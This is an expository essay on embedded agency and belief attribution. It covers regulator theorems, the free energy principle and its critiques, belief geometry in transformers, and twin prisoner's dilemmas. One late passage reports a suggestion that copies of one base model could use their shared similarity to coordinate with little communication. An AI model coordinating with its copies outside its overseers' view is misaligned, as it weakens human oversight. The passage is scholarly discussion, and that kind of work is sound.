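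Virgo and colleagues require only that a new belief include every possibility that the old belief, the action and the reading leave open. The thermostat's assigned beliefs meet this requirement when it starts in the heating state. Someone who thinks the room is at 18, 19 or 20 and turns on the heat will expect 19, 20 or 21. A reading of "warm" leaves 20 and 21, and the belief assigned to the idle state includes both. A reading of "cold" leaves only 19, and the thermostat stays in the heating state, whose assigned belief still allows 18, 19 or 20. That belief is vaguer than it could be, but the requirement permits this kind of forgetting because the belief doesn't exclude the true temperature.

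The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator with a given regulating set exactly when the belief map from that set updates consistently and, in every state, the assigned beliefs imply that the goal is being met. The proof is short because both sides of this equivalence describe the same set of pairs. In the thermostat example, every pair in the set leads to another pair in the set exactly when every temperature the thermostat "believes" possible leads to one it will "believe" possible at the next step.

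Unlike many earlier versions, this theorem applies to an agent that can't fully observe its environment. It also implies that a system that successfully regulates only itself, such as an animal keeping its body temperature steady, can be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings. But Virgo and colleagues prove the theorem only for deterministic machines, and think extending it to include chance is not straightforward.

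The assigned beliefs are true as long as the pair stays in the regulating set. If somebody opens a window and the temperature drops to 15 while the thermostat is heating, the belief that it is 18, 19 or 20 becomes false, and remains false until the heater has brought the room back to 18. So the interpretation allows false beliefs, but only when something outside the model interferes.

### Trivial models and the observer's choices

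A doorstop needs only one state to do its job. The theorem implies that it too has a model, and Virgo and colleagues accept this. Its only belief is that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open, and this belief never changes. They call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, who questions witnesses, rules out suspects and ends up in a different state depending on who did it. Most organisms and robots lie in between. Virgo and colleagues think much more can be said about what makes a model non-trivial, but they don't offer a measure of non-triviality.

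The observer chooses the good set. Suppose the thermostat jams in its heating state. If the observer counts temperatures from 18 to 21 as good, there is no regulating set, because the room keeps getting warmer. If the observer instead counts any temperature of at least 18 as good, the same jammed thermostat becomes a perfect regulator with the permanent and trivial belief that the room is at 18 or above.

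The observer also chooses among regulating sets. The working thermostat has a smaller one that contains only heating at 19 and idle at 20, and it alternates between these states forever. With this set, the observer interprets the heating thermostat as certain that the room is at 19. With the larger set, the observer interprets it as uncertain between 18, 19 and 20. Both maps are consistent, and nothing in the thermostat determines which to use. The extra certainty comes from the observer's assumption that the room started at the right temperature.

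Virgo and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Following Dennett, they add that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. It is a physical fact, for example, that the thermostat and the room never leave certain sets of pairs.

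The beliefs in this theorem are only lists of possibilities. A Bayesian filtering interpretation instead assigns each state a probability distribution. Whenever an input changes the system's state, the new state's distribution must be the one Bayes' rule gives. For example, suppose a counter attached to the 90% gauge goes up by one for each reading of heads and down by one for each reading of tails. An observer can interpret a count of n as odds of 9ⁿ to 1 that the coin is heads. Each reading of heads multiplies the odds by nine and adds one to the count, so the interpretation is consistent.

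Another observer might interpret the same counter as believing that its gauge is right only 60% of the time. Under this interpretation, which is also consistent, a count of n means odds of 1.5ⁿ to 1. A count of 2 means a probability of about 99% to the first observer and 69% to the second. Virgo and colleagues hold that it makes no sense to ask which interpretation is correct, unless the question is about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended.

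If the counter can't go above 3, another reading of heads leaves it at 3, although the odds should rise from 729:1 to 6,561:1. Neither interpretation then works exactly. Every physical counter has a limit, so Bayesian interpretations of this kind usually hold only over part of a device's range.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed a far more ambitious version of this idea. According to his free energy principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing looks as if it is inferring the state of its surroundings.

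The argument begins with a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates a system's internal states from the external ones statistically. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by also looking at the inside. In symbols, with μ for internal states, η for external states and b for the blanket:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

The blanket usually has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A cell's membrane is the usual example.

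The blanket hides external states from internal states, but the two can still be related through their averages. For each blanket state there is an average internal state and an average external state, and under suitable conditions a function σ converts the first into the second. For example, if the internal states average b/2 and the external states average 2b when the blanket is at b, then σ multiplies by four, so an average internal state of 3 goes with an average external state of 12. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2025) treats each internal state as encoding a "belief" about external states, meaning a probability distribution q over them, centred on the value that σ gives.

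Variational free energy combines the accuracy of this belief with how unusual the system's own state is:

F(μ, b) = D(q ‖ p(η | b)) − log p(μ, b)

D measures how far the belief q is from the true distribution of external states given the blanket, and is zero only when they match. If an internal state encodes a 50% chance that a coin is heads, but the chance given the blanket state is 90%, D is about 0.74 bits. The second term, surprisal, is large for states the system is rarely in, such as a fish being on dry land.

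A system that persists tends to return to its typical states, so on average it moves towards lower surprisal. If D is zero, free energy equals surprisal, so the same movement lowers free energy. Statisticians lower free energy deliberately in variational inference, a method for approximating Bayes' rule. Friston and colleagues conclude that one can describe the system as performing variational inference. They acknowledge that they "stipulate" that D vanishes and that this step looks vacuous, but argue that it makes useful interpretations possible.

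### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different papers by Friston and his collaborators defined a Markov blanket differently. One definition forbids the inside and the outside from influencing each other directly, and the other is the statistical condition above. Biehl and colleagues gave examples that satisfy each definition but not the other. A simpler example is a wall that was hot a minute ago and warmed the air on both sides before cooling. It satisfies the first definition because neither side affected the other directly. It fails the second because the temperatures of the two sides are still correlated, and the wall's present temperature doesn't explain why.

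Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the free energy lemma, the central step of the original argument. They showed that an extra assumption in later versions, combined with the ban on direct influence, prevents the sensory states from acting directly on the internal states, which makes it doubtful that the sensory states are sensory at all. They left open whether these problems can be fixed, and noted that their criticisms don't affect models in which a researcher builds an agent to minimise free energy from the start.

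Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the principle on the simplest systems it could apply to, with linear interactions, weak connections and random noise. The conditions it requires held for only a narrow range of parameters. The parts of the system generally had to influence each other equally in both directions, whereas living things act on their environments differently from how their environments act on them.

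Aguilera and colleagues' more damaging result concerns systems that do meet the conditions. The derivation describes the average rate of change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, but what a particular system does next also depends on how it reached that state. In one simulation, the path predicted by the average wandered randomly away from the most likely external state, which it was supposed to follow, and making the noise very small didn't prevent this. They compare the principle to the claim that organisms maximise their fitness on average, which could be true of a population but of very little use for predicting what one animal will do.

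In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) make a philosophical criticism by distinguishing two kinds of blanket. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are tools for analysing a statistical model, while "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and its world. The evidence supports using Pearl blankets, but only Friston blankets could settle what an agent is, and they need strong extra assumptions. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) think the distinction is helpful but too sharp, and propose a continuum between the two.

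### Inference as a way of modelling

Sakthivadivel (2022), defending the free energy principle in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted that two of the derivations by Aguilera and colleagues were largely correct and that the usual version of the principle is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a version based on whole paths, instead of states at one moment, would restore its explanatory power. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, welcomed the critique but argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misread how surprisal and free energy are related.

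The broader defence treats the principle as a way of building models. Friston and colleagues write that physicists can calculate a system's trajectory, such as a planet's orbit, without the system calculating it. In the same way, a system can conform to the principle without literally performing inference. They call the inference "a useful explanatory fiction". *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* accused the principle's supporters of confusing statistical tools with real boundaries, and this defence largely answers that charge by giving up the claim that the inference is literal. The earlier *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2024) went further, holding that anything that estimates the parameters of a probability distribution has probabilistic beliefs "by mathematical definition".

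Aguilera and colleagues' objection still applies if inference is a fiction, because a modelling method has to describe behaviour and they dispute that this one does. Friston and colleagues report a simulation in which eight identical cells move and specialise until they form a head, a body and a tail. But the researchers gave each cell a model that specified the target shape and made it minimise free energy with respect to that model. The simulation shows that the method can produce organised behaviour in a system designed around it, which Biehl and colleagues never disputed, but it isn't evidence that cells that weren't designed this way behave as the general principle implies.

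The modelling view also makes inference very common. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) accepts that two swinging pendulums that affect each other can count as inferring each other's hidden states. The paper calls this "mere" active inference, and reserves "adaptive" active inference for systems that choose actions by their expected effects on free energy, such as a simulated bacterium that learns to swim towards food. The distinction resembles the one between the doorstop and the detective, but it also specifies what the more sophisticated system must do.

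### Can the observer be dispensed with?

Virgo and colleagues list three choices that an observer makes: what to count as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. They suggest several ways to remove the observer, such as studying every possible combination of choices at once, or scoring each combination and preferring the best. For the thermostat, the first approach would produce a catalogue of all its good sets and regulating sets, a complete description that no observer has influenced. But the catalogue wouldn't include a fact about what the thermostat believes. Scoring would pick out one interpretation, but someone would have to justify the score.

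The goal could also come from biology. An organism that stops maintaining itself ceases to exist, so the good set could be defined as the states in which the organism still exists. *The Problem of Meaning* takes this approach and holds that a bacterium's need for food doesn't depend on anyone's view of it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of semantic information likewise uses a system's ability to maintain itself. This makes the goal much less arbitrary for living things. It doesn't help with the thermostat, whose survival has little to do with room temperature, or with the choice between a larger and a smaller regulating set.

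Making every belief depend on an observer also leads to a regress. The observer is a physical system too, and interpreting a thermostat presumably requires beliefs about it. If those beliefs exist only because a second observer interprets the first, the second needs a third, and so on. Friston and colleagues allow an observer to observe itself, which ends the regress but doesn't explain how the first interpretation came to be about anything. The problem is less serious for Virgo and colleagues, who claim only that one can interpret regulators as having beliefs, and don't offer a theory of what beliefs are.

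### Belief states inside trained networks

Researchers can use artificial neural networks to test how much the interpretation of a system as performing inference depends on the observer, because they can record everything inside the networks. In 2024, Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues published such a test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a process with hidden states, showing the networks only the symbols.

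An ideal Bayesian observer who knew the process would update its probabilities for the hidden states after each symbol. With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes that Shai and colleagues chose, the points form a fractal. They calculated this fractal in advance, then looked for a linear map, which can only stretch, rotate, flatten and shift, from the trained network's internal activity to the points in the triangle. The map they found reproduced the fractal.

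In another process, different beliefs about the hidden states can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. The network represented these beliefs differently, although the difference appeared only in the combined activity of several layers. It therefore represented more information about the future than it needed to predict the next symbol.

Someone who thinks beliefs are real states of a system can point out that a linear map is too simple to have created the fractal. The structure was therefore already in the network, whereas the counter needed an observer to say what a count of 2 meant. Someone who thinks inference depends on an observer's interpretation can accept all this. Shai and colleagues chose the process and knew which hidden states to look for. The same symbol sequences could come from a different set of hidden states, and an observer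 who began with those might describe the same activity as beliefs about something else. The result greatly restricts which interpretations fit the network but still allows more than one.

*General agents need world models*, a 2025 paper by Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues, proves that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper also gives a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's choices instead of its internal activity. The procedure offers the agent pairs of goals and records which one it pursues. Suppose pulling a lever works 70% of the time, and the agent can aim for either at most k successes in ten pulls or more than k. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more, because those results are more likely. The point where it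 switches gives an estimated probability of about 0.7. Longer goals and a more reliable agent make the estimate more accurate.

The proof doesn't apply to agents that only care about the next step, so a thermostat or a doorstop can succeed without such a model. Similarly, in Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, the variety of tasks also forces the regulator to keep information. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proves a result of the same type: agents able to adapt to changes in their environment must have learned a causal model of it. Virgo and colleagues suggest that their theory could provide foundations for such work. The extracted model is determined by what the agent would choose, so it doesn't depend on an observer's taste. But someone has to specify the goals and the states of the environment, and the procedure doesn't show where in the agent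 the model is or whether it is stored as a separate part.

A network can also predict well without having the model that an observer expects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer trained on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when it was trained further to output the forces on the planets, the law that best described its answers was not Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. An observer who saw only the predicted orbits could reasonably have interpreted the network as believing in Newtonian gravity, but that interpretation would have failed on the force task.

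## The case that being part of the world is an advantage

Emmy, the embedded agent, has so far mostly been at a disadvantage to Alexei, who plays his world like a video game. But being part of her world may also give her information that he lacks. The world she is trying to predict produced her, so her habits of thought may already suit it. It may also contain agents like her, in which case her own behaviour is a clue to theirs. And she may know things about herself that no observer could discover.

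### A prior that the world has already shaped

The no-free-lunch theorems, the best known of which are David Wolpert's, state that every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible learning tasks. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, explains that an algorithm that beats chance on some sequences must do worse than chance on others. The theorems therefore seem to rule out habits of thought that suit a particular world.

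Suppose a learner sees three binary symbols and has to guess the fourth. A learner that always guesses that the third symbol will repeat is right for 8 of the 16 possible sequences, and so is one that always guesses that it will change. Any other learner also gets 8 right, because each run of three symbols can be followed by 0 or 1, and the learner can guess only one of them.

This result depends on counting all 16 sequences equally. As a prior, equal counting amounts to believing that the past gives no information about the future, so an agent that held it would still give even odds on the next symbol after seeing a thousand zeros. If a 20-bit program prints zeros forever, Solomonoff's universal prior gives a thousand zeros a probability of at least about one in a million, compared with 2^(−1000) under equal counting.

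Some people have argued from the theorems that fully general intelligence is impossible. AISafety.info replies that a general AI system only has to perform well in our universe, whose laws provide a lot of structure. This answers the argument, but it doesn't explain how a learner gets a prior that suits our universe. Somebody would have to choose Alexei's prior, while Emmy may have inherited hers.

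A small model shows how this could work. In an imagined world, each symbol repeats the one before it nine times in ten. It starts with equal numbers of creatures that expect repetition and creatures that expect change. Each creature faces its own series of symbols, and a wrong guess is fatal. After one round, the survivors that expect repetition outnumber the others by 9 to 1, and after two rounds by 81 to 1. These match the odds that a coin was heads after one and two readings of heads from the 90% gauge. Selection multiplies the number of each kind of creature by a likelihood, just as Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities. If the creatures breed true, one born later will behave as if it had seen evidence, although it has seen none. Its inherited expectation is correlated with the world, because a world in which symbols usually change would have favored the opposite kind of creature.

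A good prior can prevent many mistakes. AIXI's total loss can exceed that of a 1,000-bit program by up to 1,000 bits, because AIXI's prior gives that program a weight of 2^(−1000). If an agent's prior gives the truth a probability of one in 1,024, the limit is 10 bits.

But the creatures inherited an expectation shaped only by the past. A second world could be exactly like the first until today, after which each symbol differs from the one before it nine times in ten. Both worlds would have produced the same survivors, so the inherited expectation is no evidence about which world is real. In the second world, the creatures that expect repetition would go from being right 90% of the time to 10%. Real animals have the same problem. A frog, for example, snaps at a lead pellet because small black spots used to be flies.

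One can reasonably object that the second world is less plausible because its law has to mention a date, but this objection relies on a prior that favours simple laws. The survivors' success can't justify that prior either, because the prior would have served their ancestors equally well in both worlds.

An inherited prior can allow for surprises. Suppose a creature gives a probability of one in 1,000 to the hypothesis that symbols now usually change, and each change is nine times as likely on that hypothesis as on the old one. After three changes in a row the creature still slightly favours the old hypothesis, but after four it favours the new one by more than 6 to 1. A creature that started at one in a million would need seven changes in a row to favour the new hypothesis, and one that started at zero would never do so. So the more tightly a prior fits the old conditions, the longer an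 agent may take to adapt to new ones.

Selection also favors survival rather than accuracy. If a rabbit loses a few seconds of feeding to a false alarm but dies when it fails to notice a fox, rabbits that expect foxes too often will leave more descendants than rabbits with accurate expectations.

The advantage of a shaped prior comes from an agent's history, not from being inside the world when it reasons. An engineer could give a dualistic agent the same advantage by copying the creatures' expectations into it.

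### Hypotheses that include the agent

Other agents are hard to predict because they learn. Most reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy according to what has worked before, which suits an environment with stable rules. If the environment contains other learners, past results may no longer apply. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the agent then has to predict how the others will change. Since they are also trying to predict the agent, it has to think of itself as a part of the world that they can have beliefs about.

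Their embedded Bayesian agent therefore considers hypotheses about whole universes. A universe here assigns a probability to every possible history of the agent's actions and percepts. One can normally split it into a policy, which produces the actions, and an environment, which produces the percepts and may contain other agents. The agent keeps a weighted list of universes and updates the weights twice in each step, after its own action and after the percept that follows.

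Ordinary AIXI updates only on percepts. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its list of possible policies separate from its list of possible environments. It therefore learns only about itself from its actions and only about its surroundings from its percepts. An agent with a single list of possible universes, each including both the agent and its environment, can also treat its actions as evidence about the environment.

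An agent that learns from its own actions faces Emmy's problem with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, where an action she is certain not to take has no defined value. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

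This gives the five-dollar bill a well-defined value, but not necessarily a sensible one. If Emmy takes the five only in the random universe, she estimates the consequences of taking it entirely from a universe where anything could happen.

### One agent as a gauge of another

Two agents have functional similarity when their policies share information, so that the behaviour of one is evidence about the other. Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The agents may have a common origin, like two AI systems built from the same base model or two animals that share genes, or they may have separately reached the same solution to a similar problem.

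Suppose an agent believes that it and its neighbour are each either cautious or bold, but doesn't know which. It gives a probability of 0.45 to both being cautious, 0.45 to both being bold, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. Then it sees itself do something that only a cautious agent would do. This raises the probability that its neighbour is cautious from 0.5 to 0.9, so the agent has learned about its neighbour by observing its own action.

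Meulemans and colleagues measure the degree of functional similarity in a universe by comparing the probability of its policy and environment occurring together with what it would be if the two were independent:

S = log₂ [ w(policy, environment) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ]

Here w is the agent's prior. In the example, a universe with matching agents has S = log₂(0.45/0.25) ≈ 0.85 bits, and one with mismatched agents has S = log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ −2.32 bits. The average, 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment. The 90% gauge gives the same amount of information about a coin. If the agent thought its policy and environment were independent, S would be zero in every universe, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent would then behave exactly like a dualistic one.

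Linked beliefs can also improve predictions. In a matching universe, an agent's total loss is at most log₂(1/0.45) ≈ 1.15 bits if its beliefs are linked, and at most 2 bits if it treats the two policies as independent. In a mismatched universe, linking the beliefs raises the limit from 2 bits to 4.32 bits. Averaged over all the universes, weighted by the agent's prior, predictions from linked beliefs are never worse than predictions from independent ones.

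However, that average uses the agent's own prior. An agent that already believes in similarity should expect to gain by using that belief, just as any Bayesian agent expects to gain by using its own beliefs. If two separate coin tosses had in fact decided who was cautious and who was bold, an agent that treated the two as independent would predict better. Meulemans and colleagues add that the limits on loss may be loose. In some cases the prior links policy and environment very strongly in certain universes, yet the agent predicts exactly what it would have predicted without the link.

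### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Similarity matters most when it changes what an agent should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the twin version, the two players are exact copies of each other.

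Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: q × 3 + (1 − q) × 0 = 3q

defect: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, or when q is greater than 5/7 (about 0.71). With an exact copy, q is 1, so cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. If q is 0.9, cooperating earns an average of 2.7 points and defecting earns 1.4. For an unrelated opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, q is 0.5, and the averages are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which raise the threshold to 3/4.

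This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. The calculation is wrong under causal decision theory, because neither player's choice affects the other's. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. One's own choice can't change p, so cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p points whatever p is, so a causal reasoner defects even against a perfect copy.

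The two players disagree over which probability to use. With q at 0.9, the evidential player gives the twin a 90% chance of cooperating when she imagines cooperating herself, and a 10% chance when she imagines defecting. The causal player thinks imagining a different choice is no reason to change her estimate.

Evidential reasoners can point out that they get 3 points each when they play their twins, while causal reasoners who play theirs get 1. A causal reasoner can answer that each cooperator would have got 5 instead of 3 by defecting alone, but the evidential reasoner thinks one twin can't defect without the other.

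The causal side has a better case when the correlation does not come from a shared way of choosing. Few people would want a machine to reason like Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI agent, which can expect a reward from pressing a disconnected button. Under functional decision theory, a rival to both views, twins would still cooperate because each would consider what follows from the output of their shared reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues set this theory aside as hard to formalise for agents that make many decisions in sequence.

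They choose the evidential approach because it opens new ways to cooperate and because it suits current prediction models, which can estimate what tends to accompany an action more easily than what would happen if someone intervened. Neither reason shows that evidential reasoning is correct, since the first is a welcome consequence and the second a practical convenience. To support its correctness, they cite philosophers such as Arif Ahmed, who has constructed cases in which causal reasoners choose inconsistently over time.

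An evidential agent also has to be right about the similarity. If it believes that q is 0.9 but the other player is tossing a coin, it cooperates and averages 1.5 points when it could have averaged 3.

### Learning that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues describe how two identical agents might discover their similarity by playing repeatedly. Each agent optimizes only for the current round, so it has no reason to build a reputation. It initially assigns probability α to its opponent being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes the opponent's policy was drawn independently from a large set.

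Since the agents are in fact identical and follow a fixed rule, they always make the same move. At first they both defect. A copy would certainly make the same move and an unrelated opponent might not, so each round of matching moves raises the probability each agent assigns to its opponent being a copy. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent should cooperate once it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

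For instance, take α = 0.1, and suppose that half of the policies in the set, by prior weight, defect in the first round, a quarter defect in the first two, an eighth in the first three and a sixteenth in the first four. After three rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8) ≈ 0.47

After the fourth round it is 0.64. In the fifth round both agents cooperate, and they continue to do so forever.

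The agents might also never start cooperating. Some of the policies in the set always defect against a defector, so an agent that defects can't distinguish them from a copy of itself. If these policies have a total weight of 0.2, no amount of mutual defection can raise the probability of a copy above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36. The agents then defect forever, although they are identical and would both gain by cooperating. They would have needed an initial α above 1/6 to start cooperating.

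### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by switching strategies while the other players keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is therefore never a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting if the other still cooperated. This test doesn't fit twins who reason identically, since neither can change its reasoning while the other stays the same.

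Meulemans and colleagues propose two replacements. In one, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs about the universe, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. If both twins believe that they will either both cooperate or both defect, and that the probability of both cooperating is very close to 1, then cooperating is the best choice for each. They both cooperate, which is consistent with their beliefs.

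An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to agree on what would happen if one of them chose differently. They share a list of the universes that are possible given how they are related, with a probability for each. They might be related through common ancestry, or because a designer made a program play against itself. When an agent considers an action it never takes, it uses this shared list to predict how the others would behave. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but the reverse isn't true.

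This differs from the correlated equilibrium of ordinary game theory, in which players get private messages from a common source, as drivers do from traffic lights. Unlike the twins, a driver who considers running a red light doesn't suppose that the other drivers would do the same.

The main theorem concerns repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see all of one another's moves. It requires the grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth, which here must also cover the agent's own policy. Under these conditions, the agents' play gets arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium after a finite time. If all the agents also have the same beliefs, their play gets close to an embedded equilibrium. When the agents regard their policies as independent, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result about Nash equilibria.

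The guarantee rules out almost nothing when agents have to learn their rewards from experience. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. As with AIXI, an agent that wrongly expects disaster from any change in its behavior never tests that belief, and the usual remedy is to explore more.

In this wider setting, a dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin if it gives enough probability to an environment in which its opponent copies each of its moves as it makes them. That hypothesis is false, because the opponent chooses for itself, but every round of matching moves supports it. A dualistic agent and an embedded agent can then behave identically, even though the dualistic agent believes its cooperation causes its twin's, while the embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence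 that its twin will cooperate. The embedded agent has a better reason to expect matching moves. Meulemans and colleagues point out that few people would give much weight to an environment that copies moves unless they had the prisoner's dilemma in mind, whereas it is natural to expect that similar agents exist.

### Similarity in the universal prior

The prior determines how natural it is to expect similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always links an agent's policy with its environment, so the mutual information between them is positive. This holds for any programming language and any encoding of actions and percepts, as long as there are at least two actions and two percepts. The degree of similarity has no upper bound across universes.

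The reason is that shared parts shorten a description. Suppose an agent's policy takes 1,100 bits to describe, and its environment, which contains another agent, also takes 1,100. If they have nothing in common, a description of the universe takes about 2,200 bits. But if both use the same 1,000-bit subroutine, a program needs to include it only once, and about 1,200 bits are enough. The universal prior gives a universe of 1,200 bits 2^1000 times the weight that it would have if the two parts were independent. Roughly,

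S ≈ K(policy) + K(environment) − K(universe)

where K is the length of the shortest description. In this example S is about 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues offer this formula as an intuition, since their proof has to take into account that many different programs can describe the same universe. They extend the result to any common template for agents and environments, provided that one can recover the shared subroutine from how the whole behaves.

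The theorem shows that the mutual information between policy and environment is positive, but not that it is large. A prior could link the two very strongly in a few universes and hardly at all in the rest. Meulemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the universes constructed for the proof are contrived.

They also suggest that simplicity favours a high α in the repeated game, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents. Taken on its own, this overstates how likely a copy is. If an agent has a 10-bit policy, a universe that also contains its copy gets a weight of about 2^(−10), or one in 1,024, while a universe with one particular different partner, also with a 10-bit policy, gets only 2^(−20). But there are about a thousand such partners, and their universes together weigh about as much as the one with the copy. So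 on this rough count the odds of a copy are about even, which is still enough for the agents in the repeated game to cooperate after a single round of defection.

Like AIXI, an agent with such a prior is uncomputable. It also needs a grain of truth, which joint AIXI lacks. Meulemans and colleagues provide one in two ways, with reflective oracles and with a new device they call a reflective universal inductor.

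The inductor is a universal predictor that can be part of the universes it predicts. Programs in those universes can query it for the probability of the next symbol, and its predictions take these queries into account. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't give arbitrary answers for programs that never halt. The tradeoff is that all agents using it must have the same prior, and each can query it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists, but not that one can be built.

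Many AI agents are copies or close relatives of the same base model, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest that being aware of their similarity could help these agents coordinate with little communication. Their theorems can't show how closely two such agents match in practice. A model given different instructions from its copy might make different choices, and in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two would have to make the same choice more than five times in seven for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff.

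### Predicting oneself

An agent that can predict its own behaviour also has less planning to do. With two possible actions and two possible percepts in each step, ten steps can go about a million ways. A planner doesn't have to examine them all if it considers only its next action and uses a self-model, its prediction of its own later actions, to estimate what happens after that. Meulemans and colleagues call this a one-step planner. They compare it to MuZero, a program that learned to play board games partly by predicting the results of its own searches.

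A one-step planner with a self-model can come to plan more than one step ahead. At first, it improves only its next move. As the self-model learns that the agent always makes this improvement, it predicts that the agent will do so next time too. Improving the next move on top of that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. The agent also expects to keep learning, so it doesn't value a situation as if its skill would never improve.

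Catt and colleagues conjectured that for reasonable sets of hypotheses this process leads to optimal planning. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this. They show that for some choices of programming language, an agent with a universal prior that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can end up in an environment where it never learns to do what is best according to its own beliefs. The agent has a grain of truth, so in the long run it correctly predicts its own actions, but it can predict that it will keep making a mistake and still make it. The problem disappears if the agent gradually plans further ahead.

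This theory gives an agent no special knowledge of itself. The agent learns its self-model from the record of its actions and percepts, so an outsider with the same record and the same prior would make the same predictions. Access to itself would be an advantage only if the agent knew something about its future behaviour that isn't in the record.

Researchers can test this with language models, because they can give an outsider the same record of behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about how it would respond in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour and asked it the same questions about the first. If everything a model knows about itself comes from that record, the second model should predict the first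 one's behaviour as accurately as the first model does.

The first model predicted itself better. Its predictions also remained accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour through further training. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and the method failed on tasks that were more complex or too different from the training examples.

The second model may have done worse because it was a different kind of model, so the first one's habits were harder for it to learn. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) accounted for this possibility in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked models about grammar and about which words were likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. They tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of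 a nearly identical model. They found no evidence of such privileged access.

The two studies used different tasks and training, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it does suggest another interpretation of the first study's results. A model may predict itself well because it can run much the same computation that it would run in the real situation and report the result. A closely related model could do this nearly as well, but a very different one could not. The model's apparent access to itself would then be due to functional similarity, since the available agent most similar to the model is the model itself.

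## What correlation costs in energy and what it is worth

If a belief is a physical correlation between a mind and something else, having the belief should make a physical difference. We can measure that difference in thermodynamics, where information about a molecule's location can help someone turn heat into work, and in biology, where information about the coming season can help a lineage grow faster. Both gains have upper limits that depend on mutual information. The energy the correlation requires is more disputed. Most physicists who work on the subject think that a memory must give off heat when it is reset, while the philosopher John Norton thinks that information has nothing fundamental to do with heat.

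### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that sorts the fast molecules of a gas from the slow ones. One side of the gas would get hot and the other cold without any work. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, because the total entropy of an isolated system can't fall. Thermodynamic entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. The law also forbids a machine that repeatedly takes heat from surroundings at one temperature and turns all of it into work.

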